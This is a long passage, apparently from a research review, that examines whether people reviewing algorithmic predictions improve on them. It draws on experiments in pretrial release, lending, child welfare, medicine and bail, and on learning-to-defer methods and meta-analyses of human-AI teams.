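The best-known tests of whether people can do better than this are now several years old. Green and Chen ran two experiments on Mechanical Turk, both of them prognostic. In June 2018, Green and Chen (2019), in *Disparate Interactions*, asked 554 people to predict how likely each of 25 defendants was to miss trial or be rearrested before it. Participants answered on a scale from 0 to 100 per cent, in steps of ten, and some saw a model's prediction. Their pay depended on the score

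*1 − (prediction − outcome)²*

where the outcome is 1 if the defendant violated the terms of release and 0 if not. For a defendant who complied, a prediction of 0 per cent earns 1, a prediction of 50 per cent earns 0.75, and a prediction of 100 per cent earns nothing.

People scored 0.756 on average without the model's prediction and 0.786 with it, while the model alone scored 0.807. The model also had the lowest false positive rate, at 10.1 per cent, compared with 14.8 per cent for people who saw its prediction and 17.7 per cent for those who didn't. Only 23.7 per cent of the people who saw the model's predictions beat it. In that group, 156 people described their strategy, and the ten who said they simply followed the model did best.

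The second experiment ran in March 2019 with 1,156 people in the pretrial setting and 732 in a lending setting. Green and Chen built the lending model from loans that the company Lending Club had issued in 2015. The model used seven facts, such as income, credit score and interest rate, and participants saw the same seven. Each person made 40 predictions under one of six conditions.

| Condition | What participants saw or did | Pretrial score | Lending score |
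|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | The profile only | 0.750 | 0.757 |
| Prediction | The profile and the model's prediction | 0.774 | 0.802 |
| Default | A form that already contained the model's prediction, which they could change | No clear difference from Prediction | No clear difference from Prediction |
| Update | The profile first, then the model's prediction after they had made their own, with a chance to revise | 0.782 | 0.813 |
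| Explanation | The prediction and the features that had raised or lowered it | No clear difference from Prediction | No clear difference from Prediction |
| Feedback | The prediction, then the true outcome after each answer | 0.751 | 0.779 |
| Model alone | | 0.803 | 0.823 |

Most of the conditions improved accuracy, so Green and Chen's accuracy principle largely held. But no group did as well as the model, and the groups that copied its prediction more often tended to score higher. Surprisingly, many participants who got feedback began to predict 0 or 100 per cent once they had seen an outcome, which is always yes or no. In the pretrial setting, the share who matched the model fell from 42.9 per cent on the first defendant to an average of 26.4 per cent on the rest. Loan officers who hear about defaults one at a time might also start to make predictions that are too extreme.

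No condition met the reliability principle. More confident participants did not perform better, and in two of the lending conditions they performed worse. Nor did people's ratings of the model's accuracy rise when they had seen it do well. To measure reliance, Green and Chen calculated how far the model's prediction had moved each person's answer:

*I = (p − b)/(r − b)*

Here *p* is the person's prediction, *r* is the model's and *b* is what people predict without the model. An *I* of 0 means the person ignored the model, and an *I* of 1 means she adopted its prediction. If people relied on the model appropriately, *I* should be higher where the model predicted better. This happened in one of the ten combinations of condition and setting, the Explanation condition in lending. In three of the pretrial conditions, people relied on the model less where it predicted better.

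This was a hard test. Only people in the Feedback condition learned any outcomes, so the others had little basis for judging the model's accuracy. How well a single prediction scores also depends partly on luck. If the model gives a borrower a 10 per cent chance of default, the prediction scores 0.99 if he repays and 0.19 if he doesn't, and the profile may contain nothing to tell the two cases apart. So the results may reflect the participants' situation more than their abilities. A loan officer is in much the same situation, though, since she learns outcomes late and only for the loans she approves.

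The participants were also laypeople, who on average rated themselves between slightly and moderately familiar with lending and criminal justice. Judges and loan officers may do better. But these experiments don't support the usual assumption in organisations that the person is a check on the model. In their 2020 summary, Green and Chen warn of an "empty cycle of oversight", in which an organisation adopts an algorithm to improve people's decisions and then asks the same people to oversee it.

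### Different corrections for different defendants

The experiments also tested Green and Chen's fairness principle, though only for pretrial release, because the loan data did not record race. Participants in 2018 were more strongly influenced by high scores when the defendant was black. They also predicted a higher risk than the model for 30.0 per cent of black defendants and 22.0 per cent of white ones, and a lower risk for 29.2 per cent of black defendants and 37.2 per cent of white ones.

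Race itself was not significantly associated with these departures once Green and Chen controlled for other characteristics. Participants raised the risk estimate for defendants with more arrests, convictions and missed court dates, which were more common among the black defendants in the data. The model's predictions already reflected these facts, so participants were in effect counting them twice. A loan officer could make the same mistake by reading "refuse", noticing a missed payment in the file and concluding that the applicant must be even riskier than the model predicted.

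In a 2019 experiment, the same kind of disparity appeared in every condition that showed people the model's prediction. It was smallest in the Update condition, where people made their own prediction first. When the model predicted a higher risk than people did unaided, its influence was greater for black defendants by 0.38 in the Prediction condition and by 0.07 in the Update condition.

Professionals can also follow algorithmic advice unevenly. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite a 2019 working paper by Alex Albright on bail decisions in Kentucky, where the racial gap in incarceration widened after judges began to use a risk score. One reason was that judges in whiter counties followed the score more often. Another was that judges overrode low and moderate scores more often for black defendants than for white ones.

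### What the child-welfare screeners knew

A software fault allowed De-Arteaga and colleagues to observe more encouraging behaviour in a real workplace. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, workers on a child-welfare hotline decide whether to "screen in" a call, which means sending somebody to investigate. Since August 2016, a model has given them a risk score from 1 to 20, calculated from public records about the family. If the score for the risk that a child will have to leave home reaches 18, the tool labels the case a mandatory screen-in, and a worker needs a supervisor's approval to leave it uninvestigated.

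The county later discovered that the tool had been miscalculating some of its inputs. Database queries sometimes returned zero when the true value was higher. Most scores were still right or nearly right, but workers sometimes saw a different score from the one the model should have produced. The researchers recalculated the correct scores and compared the workers' decisions with both versions, using 11,802 calls from before and after the tool's introduction.

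Workers paid attention to the tool. They investigated 58 per cent of cases that were mandatory by the correct score before the tool arrived, and 71 per cent afterwards. But they didn't follow it automatically. They investigated 66 per cent of the cases it labelled mandatory, and 57 per cent of those it labelled mandatory by mistake.

Workers were better at noticing when the score was too low. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60 per cent of those whose score should have been higher, and around 30 per cent of the others. Their suspicions seem to have been justified. After investigation, the agency opened a case for more than half of the families whose scores had been too low, compared with 15 per cent of the other families in that range.

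The hotline workers had information that the score didn't reflect. They had heard the call, and they could look up the family's records in a separate system that held the correct values. A worker could therefore notice that a score of 12 made no sense for a family with a long history in the records. The workers had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. In Green and Chen's lending experiment, by contrast, participants had only the facts that the model had already used. To spot an error, they would have had to weigh those facts better than a model fitted to thousands of cases.

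"Wrong" here means that the tool miscalculated the score, so the study doesn't show whether workers would also notice a correctly calculated score that was a poor guide to a particular family. Workers who ignored the tool completely would also have appeared to resist its errors, but the change in their decisions after August 2016 suggests that they didn't ignore it. Their resistance was also only partial. They didn't investigate 43 per cent of the cases that the tool had wrongly labelled mandatory, but they also didn't investigate many of the correctly labelled ones (fewer than 34 per cent). Some of those decisions may have been right for other reasons, such as a recent investigation of the same family.

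Later work on the same tool has looked at race. De-Arteaga and colleagues saw no sign that workers were less willing to follow the mandatory label for one race than for another. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) cites a subsequent study in which the tool's decisions alone would have been racially biased, and workers reduced the bias by overriding erroneous ones. Overrides had the opposite effect in Kentucky, so whether they help or harm a minority group seems to depend on who makes them and what those people know.

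A lender could imitate the fault safely by giving officers old files with known outcomes, after altering an input to the score in some of them. It could then count how often officers overrode the altered scores and the intact ones. These rates would be estimates of *h* and *f* for input errors, which the lender can't get from its ordinary records.

### Review without extra information

Reviewers who have only the model's inputs to go on can make decisions slightly worse. *Putting a human in the loop* (Sele and Chugunova, 2024) reports an experiment run in autumn 2021 with 292 people in Switzerland, most of them students. Participants used nine facts about each American high-school student to predict the student's percentile rank in a maths test. They could choose a recommendation from a statistical model or from another person. Both were wrong by 15 to 20 percentiles on average, and participants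 knew this.

The experiment compared full delegation, where the model's recommendation became the participant's answer, with a human-in-the-loop group, where participants could adjust the recommendation first. Even under full delegation, people chose the model 66 per cent of the time. Being able to adjust the recommendation raised this by 7 percentage points and made people more confident in their answers, but it also increased their average error from 17.4 to 18.0 percentiles.

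The reviewers did not prevent the worst mistakes, which matters more than the small difference of 0.6 percentiles. Sele and Chugunova counted an error as large if it was in the worst quarter, meaning that the recommendation was at least 26 percentiles from the truth. Reviewers adjusted 64 per cent of the recommendations with smaller errors but only 60 per cent of those with large errors, and they made smaller adjustments to the latter. If they had chosen at random which recommendations to adjust, the two rates would have been about equal.

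The likely reason is that large errors usually involve unusual students, and the nine facts don't show what makes those students unusual. Sele and Chugunova acknowledge that experts, or reviewers with other information, might do better. The participants still wanted human review. When asked how often a human should monitor algorithms in important decisions, from 0 (never) to 100 (always), they answered 75.3 on average.

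More recent evidence from professionals suggests that work experience alone doesn't solve the problem. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, asked about 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany to make hiring or lending decisions with recommendations from either a fair or a biased AI system. The professionals weren't simply approving every recommendation, but they followed the advice in 55 per cent of cases whether or not the system was biased. As with the loan-servicing agent, single cases may not have revealed the bias. EU Policy Lab (2025), the Commission's own account of the study, reports that the fair system reduced gender bias, and concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination.

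### Too much trust and too little

Automation bias leads people to follow wrong advice (an error of commission) or to miss a problem because the system didn't flag it (an error of omission). The opposite failing is algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject an algorithm's advice even when it is right. De-Arteaga and colleagues observed in 2020 that researchers had mostly found automation bias in diagnostic tasks, such as flying a plane or reading a scan, and algorithm aversion in forecasting.

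Recent studies show that people can both accept wrong advice from an algorithm and fail to follow correct advice. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), cadets at the US military academy at West Point and members of the public made an identification on their own, then could change their answer after receiving advice from an AI system. The rate of automation bias, meaning a switch to wrong advice, was 9.0 per cent for the public and 3.9 per cent for the cadets. Both groups failed to follow correct advice significantly more often than they accepted incorrect advice. Training may have made the cadets harder to mislead, but it didn't make them noticeably more willing to accept correct advice. Failing to follow correct advice matters a great deal for a lender with an accurate model, because most of the advice its officers receive is correct. The study measured only errors of commission, so it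 can't show how often people missed problems that the system hadn't flagged.

In medicine, the risk of following wrong advice may depend on experience. According to *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a paper on automation bias in pathology, Dreiseitl and Binder found in 2005 that less experienced physicians were more likely to revise their first diagnosis when a decision support system disagreed with it. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports reassuring results from a recent trial, in which the AI's displayed prediction was wrong in only 120 of 5,264 observations. In 32 observations, pathologists were less accurate after seeing the prediction, and 12 of these met the trial's strict definition of harm from adopting an erroneous output. Accuracy improved more often than it declined.

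The lung trial is good evidence that automation bias does little damage when the system is rarely wrong, but weaker evidence that the pathologists could catch the system's errors, because it made so few. Under the formula for overrides, a reviewer of a yes-or-no system with that error rate would have to be about 43 times as likely to override a wrong output as a right one to improve on the system.

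A high rate of agreement is also hard to interpret. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, from 2024, discusses RisCanvi, a system that predicts whether prisoners in Catalonia will reoffend. Its users agree with it 96.8 per cent of the time, although only 18 per cent of the people it flags go on to reoffend (its positive predictive value). The users may be rubber-stamping its predictions, but they would also nearly always agree if most prisoners were obviously low-risk.

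A little extra effort can affect how often people intervene. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by an AI system. They corrected fewer of its errors when a correction took extra effort, and people with more favourable attitudes to AI also corrected fewer. Having to explain every override in writing would probably have a similar effect on loan officers. Accuracy could rise if officers drop their weakest objections, but if they stop ringing applicants because it leads to paperwork, the lender loses the information that made some overrides worthwhile.

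### Do explanations help?

In Green and Chen's 2019 experiment, people were about as accurate with an explanation of the model's prediction as with the prediction alone. Explanations helped people in the lending setting rely on the model more when it was better, but in the pretrial setting, people given explanations relied on it more when it was worse.

Later medical studies give further reasons to doubt that people can tell when an algorithm is wrong. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a 2023 randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI recommendations reduced clinicians' diagnostic accuracy. Visual explanations did not remove the effect. It also cites work by Umerenkov and colleagues in which explanations written by language models increased physicians' agreement with the accompanying diagnoses, even though the explanations contained errors.

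Explanations can increase over-reliance on AI, but they seem to reduce it when checking the output is easy compared with doing the task alone, according to the review of earlier research in *Trusting the Tool* (2026). If the lender's screen shows "income fell 30 per cent between March and May", the officer can ring the baker and ask why, but she has nothing to check if it shows only that income contributed minus 0.4 to the score. The hotline workers had no explanations. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that a list of inputs might have exposed the fault, or might have discouraged workers from opening the original records.

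### Deciding first and showing uncertainty

Asking people to decide before they see the advice has had better results. In Green and Chen's 2019 experiment, it gave the highest accuracy and the smallest racial disparities. Part of the gain came from practice, since these participants' first answers, given before they saw the model's prediction for that case, were already better than those of people who never saw the model. In 2021, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested "cognitive forcing", interface designs that make people think before they accept advice, and found that it can reduce over-reliance. But even when they decided first, Green and Chen's participants still could not judge how accurate they or the model were.

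*From Tool to Teammate*, a later trial that enrolled US physicians between December 2024 and January 2025, compared the two orders in medicine. Some doctors saw the diagnosis from a customised version of GPT-4 before giving their own, and others gave theirs first. GPT-4 then pointed out where the two diagnoses agreed and disagreed, criticised both and invited discussion. *AI Consilium* reports that both orders led to better diagnoses than conventional resources did, but that doctors working with the AI did not automatically do better than the AI alone. So doctors can benefit from the advice even if they see it first. Deciding first also takes more time, because the officer has to form a view on every file, including the many on which the model is right.

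Another proposal is to show how uncertain the model is, so that people know where to look harder. In a 2024 review, Sterz and colleagues found that the benefits of confidence scores and of training overseers seemed inconsistent. A more recent experiment by Benk and Miller adds to the doubts. Its 290 participants judged whether a given theme was present in sets of 16 words. Some received advice the researchers had prepared with GPT-4 and calibrated to be right 70 per cent of the time. One group saw only a recommendation, and another also saw an explanation with cues about uncertainty. A third group got no recommendation, only tools for exploring the evidence, which Benk and Miller call a hypothesis-driven design.

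Accuracy and sensitivity did not differ significantly between the groups, but the threshold for saying that a theme was present did. People without AI help were cautious, with an estimated threshold of 1.16. A recommendation lowered it by 0.19, and a recommendation with an explanation and uncertainty cues lowered it by 0.34. The added information therefore made people readier to say that a theme was present without making them better at telling whether it was. Participants who knew more about the task had higher sensitivity, but their knowledge had no effect on the threshold.

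A "hit" in this experiment means finding a theme, so the results don't directly measure how well people catch an AI system's errors. A lower threshold also isn't necessarily worse, since the participants started out very cautious and some may have been too cautious. But a lender would want to know if its software was changing how much evidence officers require before they refuse an applicant, and checking accuracy alone wouldn't show this.

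The hypothesis-driven design kept the threshold about the same as it was without AI. It was also the slowest, at 48.5 seconds per decision compared with 28.9 for a plain recommendation. Loan officers who used it might think more independently, but nothing in this experiment suggests that they would make fewer mistakes.

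## When do a person and an algorithm together decide better than either alone?

Green and Chen's accuracy principle requires only that people decide better with an algorithm than without it. Complementarity is harder to achieve, because the person and the algorithm together have to outperform whichever of them is better alone.

In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) use "synergy" for complementarity, where a person and an AI together do better than either alone, and "augmentation" for the weaker result, where they do better than the person alone. Augmentation can be a sensible goal when legal, ethical or safety reasons prevent full automation. But Vaccaro and colleagues think most people who discuss the potential of human-AI teams assume synergy, because without it an organisation could just use whichever of the two performs better alone.

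### The ceiling

Suppose that the model is right in 90 per cent of cases and that officers without it are right in 80 per cent. Imagine a perfect router, which somehow knows who is right about each application and always uses that answer. It fails only when both are wrong, so

*highest joint accuracy = 1 − P(both wrong)*

The probability that both are wrong is the model's error rate multiplied by the share of its errors that the officer would also make. If their errors are independent, the officer is wrong in 20 per cent of the cases the model gets wrong, which is the same as her overall error rate. Both are then wrong in 0.1 × 0.2, or 2 per cent, of cases, so the ceiling on their joint accuracy is 98 per cent. If she is wrong in every case the model gets wrong, the ceiling is 90 per cent and she can't improve on the model.

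| Share of the model's errors that the officer would also make | Both wrong | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 100% |
| 20% (independent errors) | 2% | 98% |
| 50% | 5% | 95% |
| All | 10% | 90% |

The officer's overall accuracy matters less than how often the officer is right when the model is wrong. An officer who is right in only 60 per cent of cases, but in all the cases the model gets wrong, can improve more on the model's decisions than one who is right in 80 per cent but wrong whenever the model is. It is probably optimistic to assume that the officer's errors are independent of the model's, because some cases are hard for everyone. For example, neither can foresee that a borrower will unexpectedly lose his job a month after taking out the loan.

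Real lenders also lack a perfect router. If their errors are independent, the officers and the model disagree about 2,600 of the 10,000 applications. The model is right about 1,800 of these and the officers about 800. Siding with the model every time gives the 90 per cent accuracy the lender already had, while tossing a coin to settle each disagreement gives 85 per cent. To reach 98 per cent, the lender would have to side with the officers on all 800 and with the model on all 1,800. Overrides are risky for the same reason when the model is usually right.

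The ceiling applies to choosing between two finished answers, but some tasks allow other ways of combining judgements. If a person's estimate is too high and a model's is too low, the average can be closer to the truth than either. Two partners who discuss a case may also reach an answer that neither would have given alone.

### Where a gain can come from

A person can improve on a strong model when she has information that it lacks. The loan officer knew about the bakery's building work because she rang the applicant, and the hotline workers in Allegheny County had heard the calls. A person can also help when she has only the same file as the model, if she makes mistakes on different cases. A model fitted mostly to salaried borrowers may have been fitted to little data on fishing businesses, and an officer in a harbour town may read their accounts better than the model does, even if she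 is worse at judging all other applicants.

The two advantages help only once a person or a system decides whose answer to use. The officer usually makes that choice after seeing the model's recommendation. The experiments on overriding suggest that people often choose badly, so some researchers have tried letting the system choose instead.

### Deferral

Under deferral, the system sends some cases to a person and decides the rest itself. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) mentions content moderation at Facebook, where an algorithm filters out posts that are easy to recognise as inappropriate and human moderators screen the others.

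In the older version, rejection learning, a model passes on every case about which it isn't confident enough. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, objected that this ignores who receives the case. In their example, a model that is bad at detecting melanomas without pigment would hand such cases to a doctor. If the doctor is even worse at detecting them, patients would do better with the uncertain model. Madras and colleagues therefore proposed "learning to defer", in which the decision to pass also depends on the person's strengths and weaknesses.

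At the lender, it would work like this:

1. The lender collects past applications. For each one it needs the facts in the file (*x*), the correct decision (*y*) and the decision an officer made (*m*).
2. It trains a classifier, which predicts the correct decision from the facts and estimates how likely that prediction is to be right.
3. It trains a router, which estimates from the same facts how likely an officer is to be right.
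4. When a new application arrives, the system compares the two estimates and sends the case to an officer if

*P(officer is right | x) ≥ P(model is right | x)*

Mozannar and Sontag proved that this rule gives the fewest errors, on average, if the two probabilities are correct. Their framework can also include the cost of the person's time. If the hour an officer spends on a file costs the lender 5 per cent as much as a wrong decision, the file should go to the officer only if the officer is at least 5 percentage points more likely than the model to be right.

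Suppose the lender has three kinds of applicant. The simple confidence rule in the table refers any case to a person if the model is less than 85 per cent sure.

| Applicants | Number | Model right | Officers right | Who decides under the confidence rule | Who decides under learning to defer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salaried | 8,000 | 95% | 81% | Model | Model |
| Self-employed | 1,000 | 60% | 80% | Officer | Officer |
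| New firms | 1,000 | 80% | 72% | Officer | Model |
| Overall accuracy | | 90% | 80% | 91.2% | 92.0% |

Learning to defer does better than either the model or the officers alone, and the officers handle only 1,000 applications instead of 10,000. The result is still far below the ceiling, which is about 98 per cent if errors are independent within each group. The router uses only the information in the file, so it can pick up that officers tend to do well with self-employed applicants, but it can't take into account that this particular baker had building work.

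An officer who receives a deferred case doesn't have to notice that the model is wrong. In the basic version, she decides without the model's advice, so automation bias can't affect her decision. But no officer reviews the other 9,000 applications. A salaried applicant with a good explanation for a missed payment won't get a call, because officers have been less accurate than the model on applicants like him. If the lender also employs officers to give applicants a hearing, applicants often won't get one under a deferral rule designed for accuracy.

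Deferral can also affect fairness. Madras and colleagues argue that if the human decision-maker is biased against some group, a less biased model should defer less often on that group's cases. Their training method can penalize differences between groups in false positive and false negative rates. The penalty applies to all of the system's decisions, including those the person makes.

### A better model can be a worse partner

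The steps above train the classifier as if it had to decide every case, and then work out which cases to pass on. Mozannar and Sontag show that this can waste a simple model's limited capacity. In their example, the data contain a large group, which the expert classifies perfectly, and a smaller one. The model can only separate the two possible answers with a straight line. A line fitted to all the data suits neither group, but if the expert handles the large group, the line can be fitted well to the small one. This specialised classifier would score poorly if tested on all cases, even though the team that includes it does better.

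To train both parts together, Mozannar and Sontag add "defer" to the model's possible answers, so that the lender's system would choose between approving, refusing and deferring. For each past case, training tries to reduce

*loss = −log p(y) − 1[m = y] · log p(defer)*

where *p* is the probability that the system gives to each answer, and the bracket equals 1 if the officer was right and 0 if she wasn't. When she was wrong, only the correct decision reduces the loss. When she was right, deferring reduces it as well. They prove that minimising this loss leads to the best deferral rule in principle, though with limited data or a restricted model it may not.

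The quality of a model can also change how hard people work. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites a 2022 study by Dell'Acqua in which recruiters with a higher-quality AI system read CVs less carefully and performed worse than recruiters whose AI was deliberately imperfect.

Even information that a lender removes for the sake of fairness may matter to the person who uses the prediction. Gillis, McLaughlin and Spiess (2023), in *On the Fairness of Machine-Assisted Human Decisions*, consider a decision-maker who starts with a mistaken belief about the difference between two groups and updates it sensibly when she sees a prediction. Suppose a loan officer believes that women are 10 percentage points less likely to repay than men with the same file, and that there is really no difference. If the model ignores gender, its prediction may change her estimate for both, but it gives her no reason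 to narrow the gap. If it makes separate predictions for men and women, then in the simplest version of their theory her new gap is

*w × (the gap she believed in) + (1 − w) × (the gap in the data)*

where *w* is the weight she gives to her earlier belief. With a weight of one quarter and no gap in the data, her gap shrinks to 2.5 points. The more data the prediction rests on, the smaller *w* becomes.

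Gillis and colleagues asked people to estimate others' scores in a maths test from their age, gender and education, along with the average score of similar test-takers. Women had done better than men, but participants who saw a single average for both sexes predicted, overall, that men had done better. When participants saw separate averages for men and women, the gap they predicted was indistinguishable from zero. The results were preliminary, and participants seem to have misjudged how education relates to maths scores among women and men, rather than held a low opinion of women with similar profiles. The law may also restrict the use of gender in a credit model.

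### What deferral takes for granted

Most of the evidence for deferral comes from simulations. Madras and colleagues found real decision-making data hard to obtain, so they simulated people who were accurate, biased or inconsistent. Mozannar and Sontag tested their method on ordinary images, offensive language and chest X-rays, and simulated the experts for the X-rays. These tests show that the mathematics can work when the person behaves as the method assumes, but a bank can't be sure that its officers behave that way.

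The rule assumes, for instance, that an officer's skill stays the same. A router trained on last year's decisions won't account for the harbour town expert's retirement since then. Deferral might itself change an officer's performance, because she would see one unusual file after another and few routine ones to compare them with. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) addresses changing skill, and *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) addresses a changing set of experts.

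Basic deferral also assumes that somebody is free to take each case. If the rule selects 1,500 applications and the officers can review only 1,000, the lender could send them the ones where their advantage over the model is greatest. That works if all the applications arrive at once, but when they arrive through the day, sending one to an officer may delay a more important one. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) studies this situation with a language model that either answers a query or sends it to a queue for human experts. The penalty for deferring a query depends on how busy the experts are, and the system learns from an expert's answer only after the query has reached the front of the queue.

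A system that assigns cases to people also needs past human decisions, ideally by the people who will receive the cases. *Learning To Defer To A Population With Limited Demonstrations* (2025) describes a method that needs as few as 50 labels per expert, which it uses to generate artificial labels for other cases. On three datasets, this closed most of the performance gap to a system with full information about the experts. But the method assumes that an expert treats similar cases similarly, so it would work poorly for an officer whose mistakes follow no pattern.

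### What the experiments add up to

In most experiments on human-AI teams, the person, not a router, makes the final decision. Vaccaro and colleagues searched three databases for experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They included only those that measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. Their search returned 5,126 papers, of which 74 qualified. Those 74 contained 106 experiments and 370 separate results.

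The studies measured performance in different ways, so the researchers converted the results to Hedges' *g*. This is the difference between two average performances divided by the standard deviation, with a correction for small samples. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.

| Comparison | Average *g* | 95 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Together, compared with people alone | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
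| Together, compared with the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The same, for tasks that involved choosing between options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| The same, for tasks that involved creating content | 0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| The same, where the AI was better than people | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| The same, where people were better than the AI | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |

The AI usually helped people, but on average an organisation would have done better by using the person or the AI alone, whichever was stronger. Creative tasks looked more promising than decisions, but only 34 results covered them, and the average gain could be due to chance.

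The most useful finding for a lender is the difference between the last two rows. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate it with a study that used the same design for several tasks. In identifying birds, people alone were right 81 per cent of the time, the AI alone 73 per cent, and the two together 90 per cent. If their errors were independent, at least one of them would be right about 95 per cent of the time. That is the most a team could achieve by choosing between their answers, so these teams achieved a good part of the possible gain. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55 per cent of the time and the AI alone was again right 73 per cent of the time. Together they reached 69 per cent, which is worse than the AI alone and well below the ceiling of about 88 per cent for independent errors.

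Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better than the AI at a task are also better at judging when to trust it. This is a hypothesis, but it fits the experiments, because people made the final decision in over 95 per cent of the human-AI systems. If it is right, a lender whose model is clearly better than its officers probably shouldn't expect them to improve on it only by reviewing its recommendations. Only three of the experiments assigned people and AI separate parts of a task in advance. Their average effect was positive, at 0.22, but far too uncertain to show whether dividing the work is better.

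A particular team might do much better or worse than these averages, because nearly 98 per cent of the variation in the comparison with the better partner went beyond what sampling error would explain. The comparison is also slightly unfair to teams. If people and AI are about equally good, the one with the higher measured score may have been lucky, and the team has to beat that score. The results may also depend on the period. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the studies from 2022 and 2023 showed no overall effect in either direction.

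More recent evidence, however, agrees with the original result. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeats the earlier analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to do the searching, reading and calculation. It includes 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the original. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (*g* = −0.35). Removing outlying experiments narrowed the second difference to −0.20, which was still statistically significant.

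Complementarity has been studied less than the number of papers suggests. Only 171 of the 1,955 results include a measurement of the AI alone, and those come from 54 experiments. The AI agents may also have made mistakes. The researchers checked 30 papers at each stage themselves, and a second AI agent from another company's model family agreed with 83 per cent of the decisions about which full papers to include. It attributed the disagreements to papers it couldn't open, and found no errors in the numbers it checked.

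Teams in which people and AI handled different parts of the work did better relative to the stronger partner working alone. This is encouraging for deferral and other ways of dividing tasks, but it is only a correlation. Experiments that divide the work may also differ in other ways, and the researchers tested many characteristics without correcting for the number of tests.

Medical trials also need both comparisons, with the doctor alone and with the AI alone. The trial with a customised GPT-4 is good evidence of augmentation but much weaker evidence of complementarity, because physicians using the AI did not necessarily outperform the AI alone. The lung pathology trial also tests augmentation, since it compared pathologists before and after they saw the AI's prediction. GPT-4 is now several generations old. If newer systems are further ahead of doctors on such cases, the earlier experiments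 suggest complementarity will be harder to achieve, at least while the doctor has the final say on every diagnosis.

### Outcomes that nobody sees

In laboratory studies, researchers usually know the right answer to every case, but elsewhere the decisions often determine which outcomes anyone can observe. A lender never learns which refused applicants would have repaid. Similarly, a court sees how the defendants it released behave, but not how those it detained would have behaved if released. Researchers call this the selective labels problem.

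Missing outcomes for refused applicants can make an algorithm look better than it is. Suppose 100 self-employed applicants each have one bad quarter. Loan officers phone them all and approve the 20 with the most convincing explanations, of whom 18 repay. Of the 80 they refuse, 48 would have repaid, but the lender can't observe this. Its records therefore show a 90 per cent repayment rate for such applicants, and a model fitted to those records may recommend approving them all. If the lender did so, 34 of the 100 would default. The officers also get no credit for the 32 refusals that were right, because the lender's accounts don't record them as successes.

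This also limits some of the evidence on human-AI decisions. Green and Chen built their lending experiment from loans that a company had already issued, so it couldn't test how well people or the model judge applicants the company had turned down. Deferral has the same weakness in lending, because training the router to identify where officers are better than the model requires cases where the correct decision is known. The lender has no record of the correct decision for applicants it refused.

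A lender could approve a small random sample of the applicants it would normally refuse and see whether they repay. This costs money, and a court or hospital may have no acceptable equivalent. Courts often assign cases almost at random, so some researchers instead compare the outcomes of cases given to stricter and more lenient judges.

### A judge with and without a risk score

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) uses randomisation to avoid part of the problem. Suppose the lender randomly divides 2,000 applications into two equal groups and shows officers the model's recommendation for only one group.

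| | With the model | Without the model |
|---|---|---|
| Approved and repaid | 650 | 620 |
| Approved and defaulted | 50 | 60 |
| Refused | 300 | 320 |

The lender doesn't know the number of applicants in each group, *N*, who would have repaid if approved. Because it assigned applicants at random, *N* should be about the same in both groups. Officers wrongly refused *N* − 650 applicants with the model and *N* − 620 without it, which is 30 fewer with the model whatever *N* is. They also made 10 fewer bad loans with the model, so it prevented about 40 errors. The lender can therefore tell whether the model helped without knowing how many errors officers made in total. The calculation assumes that seeing the recommendation affects repayment only through the officer's decision. It would fail if officers told borrowers their scores and this changed whether they repaid.

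Ben-Michael and colleagues applied this reasoning to 1,891 cases from their own trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. At a first hearing there, a judge either releases the arrestee on a signature bond, which requires no deposit, or demands cash bail. In a random half of the cases, the judge received the Public Safety Assessment, which uses age and criminal history to score the risk that the arrestee will miss court, commit a new crime or commit a new violent crime. A fixed formula turns the scores into a recommendation. The researchers counted cash bail as an error if the arrestee would have behaved well on a signature bond, and a signature bond as an error if the arrestee misbehaved.

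Seeing the recommendation raised the judge's rate of agreement with it from about 70 per cent of cases to about 75 per cent. But it made no statistically significant difference to the judge's error rate for any of the three kinds of misconduct.

Comparing the judge with the score alone is harder, because the score never decided a case alone. Where the judge demanded cash bail and the score recommended a signature bond, nobody knows what the arrestee would have done on a signature bond. Ben-Michael and colleagues therefore calculated the best and worst results the score could have had, given the data they observed. When the two disagreed, the score's recommendation was usually harsher than the judge's decision, so fewer outcomes were unknown. Without the score's help, the judge chose a signature bond in 195 cases where the score recommended cash bail, and the outcomes of those cases are known.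 The judge chose cash bail in only 89 cases where the score recommended a signature bond.

Even with this uncertainty, the score alone would have led to substantially more unnecessary cash bail than the judge did. For new violent crime, the score's overall error rate was also significantly higher. Whether the judge or the score is preferable depends partly on how bad each error is. For missed court dates, the researchers could conclude that the judge was better if unnecessary cash bail was at least 1.63 times as bad as wrongly granting a signature bond. For violent crime the threshold was 0.35, so the judge was preferable even if wrongly granting a signature bond was twice as bad as unnecessary cash bail.

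This differs from Green and Chen's experiments, in which laypeople did worse than a model at predicting defendants' behaviour. The two studies used different scores and measured errors differently, but a professional with more information than a written profile may also contribute more to the decision. That makes the lack of a gain more surprising, since teams in the meta-analysis tended to achieve complementarity when the person was better than the AI. One possible reason is that the judge already knew most of what went into the score, such as the arrestee's age and criminal record.

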